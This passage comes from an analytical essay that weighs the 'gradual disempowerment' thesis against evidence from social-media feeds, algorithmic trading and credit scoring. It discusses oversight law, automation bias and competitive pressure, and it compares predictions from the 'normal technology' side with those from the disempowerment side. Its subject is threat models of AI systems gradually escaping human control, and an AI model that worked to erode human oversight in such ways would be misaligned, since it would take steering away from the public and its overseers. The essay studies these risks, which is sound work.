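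On the scorecard, the applicant lost 25 points for the late payment, 15 for the age of their oldest account, and 10 each for card use and debt payments. A simple notice could list these facts in that order. Unlike the statement the Court of Justice suggested, the list wouldn't show how much would have to change for the lender to say yes. But the applicant would learn the reasons, or how to get them, without first having to know about a legal right.

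Machine learning makes the main reasons for a credit score harder to identify. Suppose a model lowers the score sharply only when an applicant has both high card use and large debts. Either fact could count as the main reason, because removing either would remove the penalty. Two reasonable methods of measuring how much each fact contributed to the score might rank them differently.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, said in guidance issued in 2022 and 2023 that a lender can't use a model so complex that the lender is unable to give specific and accurate reasons. It also said a lender can't pick the nearest item from a standard checklist if that isn't the real reason. The bureau can withdraw its guidance, but the duty to give reasons comes from an act of Congress, which makes no exception for AI models.

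In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against "disparate impact", where a practice harms one group more than others even if nobody intended it to. This matters for automated lending because each rejected applicant could receive a notice with accurate reasons and still not learn that the model refused one group far more often than another.

### When the EU's AI Act will apply

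The EU's AI Act will add duties that apply even if a refused applicant does nothing. It classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The maker must design the software so that people can oversee it, understand its limits and decide not to follow it. The Act specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The lender must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision.

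These rules cover reviewers' authority well, but they deal less with whether reviewers have information the model lacks or learn from their mistakes. A lender could train its staff about automation bias, let them reject the score, and still show them only the data behind the score. The training also doesn't guarantee that staff will overcome the bias.

The duties for credit assessment were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, says that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late, as were the national bodies that will check compliance. As of December 2026, the duties do not yet bind lenders.

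The GDPR's restrictions apply in the meantime, though they too could change. The European Commission wants to move away from the general ban on solely automated decisions and make such decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour. Member states' governments seem less keen. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early draft of their joint position dropped the proposal to weaken Article 22. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the governments agreed on a position in October 2026 and were then due to negotiate a final text.

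### Do borrowers use these rights, and do decisions change?

The two European cases show that individuals can force credit agencies to explain themselves, but slowly. OQ complained to the data protection authority in her state in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, more than five years after she first complained. By then SCHUFA said it had already erased the disputed score. The judgment didn't get her the loan, though it settled how the law applies to scores.

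Few people would go through this for one loan, let alone for a phone contract at €10 a month. The benefit for everyone else depends on whether agencies now explain their scores without a legal dispute. Measuring that benefit would require knowing how many refused applicants ask for an explanation or a human review, and how many of them then get a different decision. The judgments do not provide these figures.

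There is better data on a related right in the United States. When a lender turns someone down because of their credit report, that person can get a free copy and dispute errors in it. In a 2012 report to Congress, the Federal Trade Commission described a study in which 1,001 consumers checked their reports with expert help. About 26% found and disputed at least one error that might have affected their score. A credit agency changed the reports of 21% of all participants, and the scores of 13% changed as well. About 5% of participants saw their score rise enough to put them in a better risk category, which could mean a lower interest rate.

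So disputes can change outcomes, and because the system covers most American adults, 5% is millions of people. But participants had help that most people don't get, and since they all checked, the study doesn't show how many people check on their own. The figures are also more than a decade old and cover errors in the data, not in the scoring model.

Errors in the model are much harder for an applicant to challenge. An applicant can prove that a late payment on their record belongs to someone else. To prove that the model takes off too many points for late payments in general, they would need the repayment records of thousands of other borrowers. Lenders and credit agencies hold those records, and a regulator could demand them, but an applicant's right to an explanation of their own refusal doesn't include them.

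## Do these cases support the prediction of gradual disempowerment?

Feeds, trading programs and credit scores support the early steps of the prediction better than the later ones. People did hand over many decisions, and competition explains part of the handover. But most of the power went to companies, and the clearest losses of steering lasted less than an hour. To get from these three cases to gradual disempowerment, someone would have to accept five claims:

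1. Automated systems took over decisions that people used to make.
2. People became less able to redirect those decisions.
3. Competition drove this, and nobody chose it.
4. More capable AI will face the same pressures in many more fields.
5. The losses will add up and be hard to reverse.

The conclusion needs all five claims to be true. Someone who gave each claim an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, should give all five together about a 33% chance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly warns that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the entire pathway. But a low figure wouldn't make gradual disempowerment itself unlikely, because Kulveit and colleagues don't base their case on these systems.

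### Which decisions people handed over

Automated systems have taken over many decisions, but mostly frequent, small ones. A trading program picks the minute of a sale, while a fund manager often still picks the stock. Software approves car loans, but people still decide most large loans to businesses. Nobody ever sorted thousands of posts by hand for each user, so some of the decisions a feed ranker makes are new.

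Much of the software is also simpler than the term "AI" suggests. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss about 50 uses of models that predict people's behavior to make decisions about them, such as estimating someone's risk of committing a crime. Most of these models rely on decades-old statistical methods and a small set of facts that people picked. When a lender uses such a model to score applicants and refuses everyone below 560, its managers have arguably made the decision in advance and left the arithmetic to a computer. This is much less true of X's ranker, because X's own staff can't tell from the code how a blue checkmark affects a post's ranking.

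### Power that went to companies

Facebook's managers reset their ranking weights several times, and Fannie Mae dropped its minimum credit score with 11 days' notice. A fair objection is that people as a whole have lost nothing in these cases, because some people gained what others lost. Narayanan and Kapoor still list inequality and concentration of power among the risks that would matter most if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, because people and organizations will use it to advance their own interests. But they think these risks are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

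People in the experiment with alternative rankings spent no less time on X, so its managers had more freedom than they were using. This counts against one possible defence of the prediction, that managers aren't really free because a company that ranked posts less aggressively would lose its users to one that didn't.

In the flash crash and at Knight Capital, people did lose control, and no company gained it. Chin and colleagues cite a proposal to judge losses of control by their severity and duration. Both accidents were severe for those involved, but they soon ended. Gradual disempowerment requires losses that are severe and lasting, and none of the three fields has yet produced a clear example.

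### Did the public ever control editors and loan officers?

Automation can't have taken much control from the public if the public had little to begin with. A newspaper reader in 1990 couldn't choose what went on the front page, and a loan applicant had no say over the loan officer's hunches. Chin and colleagues mention a broader version of this objection, that people never had control in the first place.

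By some measures the public now has more control, because outsiders can inspect these systems more closely than most could inspect an editor's judgment. American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, European investigators obtained TikTok's internal documents, and anyone can read much of X's ranking code.

The objection is incomplete because editors, brokers and loan officers were themselves members of the public. They could refuse an order, leak a memo or feel ashamed in front of their neighbors. This is part of the implicit control that Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken as institutions need people less. That control hasn't disappeared, because the companies still need staff. Much of what outsiders know about Facebook's 2018 ranking change, for example, comes from documents that an employee copied.

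Human decision-makers also made different mistakes. Suppose every loan officer wrongly refuses 10% of sound applicants, for unrelated reasons. A sound applicant who tries three officers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being refused by all of them. If three lenders use the same score and cutoff, with the same 10% error rate, the chance is 1 in 10. Real loan officers often shared prejudices, so an applicant from a group they distrusted may have faced much worse odds than 1 in 1,000. Whether automation reduced a person's control therefore depends partly on how the old decision-makers had treated people like them.

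### How much competition explains

The race for speed in trading is the best evidence that competition can trap firms in a situation that none of them would choose. Feeds provide some evidence too, since Narayanan and Kapoor write that TikTok pressured its competitors to fill their own feeds with more recommendations. But car lenders seem to have felt less of this pressure, since some remained much more automated than others for years.

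Competition also takes place under rules that people set. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that companies in many industries, including American meatpacking, mining and steamboats, once competed by neglecting safety. They say this stopped when regulation made the companies bear the costs.

Suppose a firm would save $2 million a year by dismissing the people who review its software's decisions, and the extra mistakes would cost its customers $5 million. If customers recover only $500,000 from the firm, it gains by dismissing the reviewers, and a rival that keeps them is at a disadvantage. If a court or regulator makes the firm pay the full $5 million, it gains by keeping them, and competition favors human review. A legislature that leaves the costs with customers has therefore played a part in the loss of human review, even if no firm wanted it.

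This remedy works only if someone can trace the harm to the firm. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media has gone differently from aviation or self-driving cars. Market forces were arguably too weak to make the companies serve the public, regulators were slow, and researchers still disagree about how much harm the feeds cause. Wrongful refusals of credit are also hard to detect, whereas a trading firm's losses appear in its own accounts almost at once. Competitive pressure is therefore most worrying where the harm is hard to trace.

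### From three narrow systems to general AI

Feeds, trading and credit attract researchers partly because they have caused scandals and crashes, so they may give too gloomy a picture of automation. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a similar concern about the AI Incident Database, which draws on news reports and so shares their biases. A fairer sample would include self-driving cars, where Waymo, which was cautious, leads the industry on safety, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its license and fell behind. But it would also include hospital software from the company Epic that was meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software did well in internal tests and then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

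The sample could also be biased in the other direction, because a loss of control that nobody noticed would produce no headlines and few studies. Three cases can show that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is.

The systems are also narrow. A credit score can't plan, negotiate or take on other kinds of work, so its record is weak evidence, whether worrying or reassuring, about AI that can. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, which left people free to move into more complex work. An AI that could do nearly all mental work would leave them fewer kinds of work to move into. The safeguards that worked in trading also relied on narrowness. A bank can cap the value of an order because sending orders is the main way a trading program does damage, but an AI agent that could also sign contracts, write emails and hire contractors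 would need many more limits.

The incentives and weaknesses of the people around the system carry over better to more capable systems. A manager competing with a cheaper rival and a reviewer who has three minutes per file face much the same pressures however capable the software is.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to move slowly, because a system has to prove reliable on less important tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. They note that factories took almost 40 years to get large productivity gains from electricity. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that only about 12% of American doctors in a 2024 survey used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Those figures are now two years old. The argument also fits feeds poorly. Companies never had to prove that a ranker was safe, because few people thought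 of ordering posts as an important decision until rankers were already doing it for billions of users.

The two sides disagree most sharply about whether people working with AI will keep outperforming AI alone. If they do, employers will have a reason to keep people involved. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this in most fields, though they accept that in chess the human partner can do little better than defer to the machine. In the lending experiments, a program working alone made more profitable car loans than the lender's staff, but suppliers did better when their employees could adjust a score using private information.

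Sharma and colleagues describe a possibility between these two. People might work in a team with an AI but let its judgment replace their own, and the team might still outcompete people working without AI. Important work could then drift away from human values even though a person had approved all of it.

In a keynote published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said his framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. The guide says the framework is more likely to be wrong if that happens. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on such a break, since they think steady progress would be enough for gradual disempowerment.

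### Do the losses add up, and can people reverse them?

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in different fields to reinforce one another, as when companies that have grown rich by replacing workers spend some of that wealth on influencing the government. The three cases provide the least evidence on this claim, because most studies cover one field at a time. Washington's pressure on the European Commission to enforce its platform rules less strictly is slight evidence of this. But the Commission has continued to bring cases, and governments had commercial reasons to lobby each other long before recommender systems existed.

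People in these fields have often reversed individual settings but seldom the handover itself. No major stock market, for example, has gone back to relying mainly on floor traders. That may be because the new arrangement is cheaper and most people prefer it. But reversal can also become harder with time. Kulveit and colleagues warn that firms and workers will stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which would make the replacement more likely. Lenders had a minor version of this problem during the pandemic, when those that wanted more human judgment had too few underwriters to provide it.

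Economists call it lock-in when a choice becomes hard to undo because so much has been built around it. The United States, for example, had more than twenty incompatible railway track widths before the Civil War, and then settled on one. Changing that width now would be extremely expensive, but nobody feels disempowered by it. Lock-in threatens people's influence only if the thing they can't change keeps making decisions they would want to change.

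### Jedlička's objection that societies push back

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. According to Jedlička, the many feedback loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe are all reinforcing loops, in which a change leads to more of the same. He says Kulveit and colleagues ignore dampening loops, in which a change provokes a reaction that limits it. For example, workers who lose their jobs might organize, strike and vote, and so slow down automation.

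Plenty of historical examples support Jedlička. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters have gone on strike over AI, and activists have held hunger strikes and tried to corrupt the data that companies use to train it. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers may be better placed to organize than the Luddites were, because many are highly skilled. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an even stronger precedent, the backlash against nuclear power that severely limited its growth in many countries.

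Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. In credit scoring, for example, EU law already restricts fully automated decisions, while American law mostly requires lenders to explain them. He adds that predictions can be self-defeating. If enough people expect AI to take over, their reaction could redirect its development before it does. He calls this a "social singularity".

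Kulveit and colleagues do mention strikes, boycotts and unions, but they argue that these lose their force once employers can manage without the people involved. The historical examples can't show whether this is right, because in all of them the economy still depended on human labor. Even then, as Jedlička acknowledges, the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

He also concedes that society might drift for a long time, much as Kulveit and colleagues describe, before unrest suddenly broke out, and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades or permanently. He warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of assuming that people will escape the next danger because they escaped previous ones. His objection therefore gives good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but less reason to doubt that it could happen.

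The three cases do contain dampening loops, in which harm provokes resistance that slows the loss of human control. Alabama sued TikTok, the European Commission challenged the app's recommender system, and two people took disputes over credit assessments to Europe's highest court. But most of this resistance came from officials and a few individuals. A mass movement needs a harm that people can see, and an unfair credit score is much harder to see than a power loom.

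### Will ordinary institutions learn to govern AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from the evidence that societies usually learn to govern powerful technologies, and that AI is no exception. Its effects depend on how people deploy it, so companies, courts and governments have many opportunities to step in. They cite the flash crash as an example, because regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers.

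They prefer audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic stops to having a person approve every decision. They predict that such a reviewer would usually approve decisions without checking them, or that the firm would lose out to a less careful rival. The accidents at Knight and Citigroup support that preference. They also expect market forces to be the main reason firms keep control of AI, since poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be profitable. That was true of Knight's router, but engagement ranking can make money while showing people posts they don't want.

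Later discussion exposed a weak point in this reading. The journalist Derek Thompson discussed whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that he accepted their view of AI's slow economic effects but wanted extraordinary government action against its dangers. They argued for improving ordinary policymaking instead, but conceded that "we are not great at normal policymaking", at least in the United States. That concession is serious if institutions have to learn in order to keep people in control.

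Lee Vinsel, who writes about technology, offered newer support in November 2026 in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, where he said people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". He may be right, but people also took up ranked feeds in a normal way, and that doesn't show they kept control of them.

Institutions in the three fields did learn, but slowly and usually after a visible failure. Citigroup's London office, for example, did not adopt a limit already used in New York until after its accident in 2022. Almost nine years passed between Facebook's decision to rank for "meaningful social interactions" and the European Commission's demand that TikTok change what its ranker learns from. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that institutions can improve and still fall behind if the power of the systems they oversee grows faster.

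A slow change may never produce a failure that prompts people to act. Suppose a lender gets 2,000 applications a year from one group, and its approval rate for them falls by one percentage point a year, from 60% to 50% over a decade. Chance alone would typically change the rate by about 1.6 points from one year to the next. An alarm set to go off when the rate fell by more than three points in a year would not go off in about nine years out of ten. But if the lender compared each year with the first, it would probably notice the fall by the fourth year.

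*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same problem for military AI. It warns that people might not notice a series of small losses of control until they had already given up their authority, and suggests long-term studies that could reveal the trend earlier. People can therefore detect slow drift, but only if somebody keeps a fixed baseline and has a reason to check for changes.

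### What each side should expect to see

Both sides have made some specific predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and they expect that share to shrink toward zero if AI replaces human labor. The table combines both sides' predictions with what their arguments imply for systems like those in the three cases.

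| What to watch | If institutions learn to govern AI | If gradual disempowerment is under way |
|---|---|---|
| Important decisions | AI takes them over slowly, after proving itself on smaller ones | AI takes them over quickly, and firms with strict human oversight lose business |
| People working with AI | They outperform AI alone in most fields | AI alone pulls ahead in one field after another |
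| Jobs and pay | More people work at supervising AI, and workers keep a large share of income | Workers' share of income falls and stays down |
| Human skills | Firms keep enough trained staff to take decisions back | Firms stop training people for work they expect AI to do |
| Responses to harm | Fixes come sooner, sometimes before an accident | New systems spread faster than fixes for the old ones |
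| Resistance | Protests and lawsuits lead to rules that last | Companies use their wealth to weaken or repeal the rules |

No single row would settle the dispute. For example, X's feed changed opinions partly by changing whom people followed, so a feed could shift public opinion even if AI never became especially good at persuasion.

Both sides could also explain away evidence against their views. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, so if governments failed to control AI, they could answer that governments hadn't taken the advice. Kulveit and colleagues say people could grow richer while losing influence, so they could argue that years of prosperity had hidden the loss. The two sides could avoid this by agreeing now on what would count in favor of each view. For example, they could set thresholds for the share of British financial firms giving AI agents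 broad autonomy in 2030, and decide what evidence would show that the firms could still take back the decisions they had delegated.

The European case against TikTok may provide an earlier test. If the Commission's demand becomes binding and TikTok's feed stops sending vulnerable users long runs of similar videos, a public institution will have changed a major recommender system against its owner's wishes. If TikTok changes the feed's inputs but the long runs continue, that would be evidence that the legal power to give orders isn't enough to control what a feed shows.
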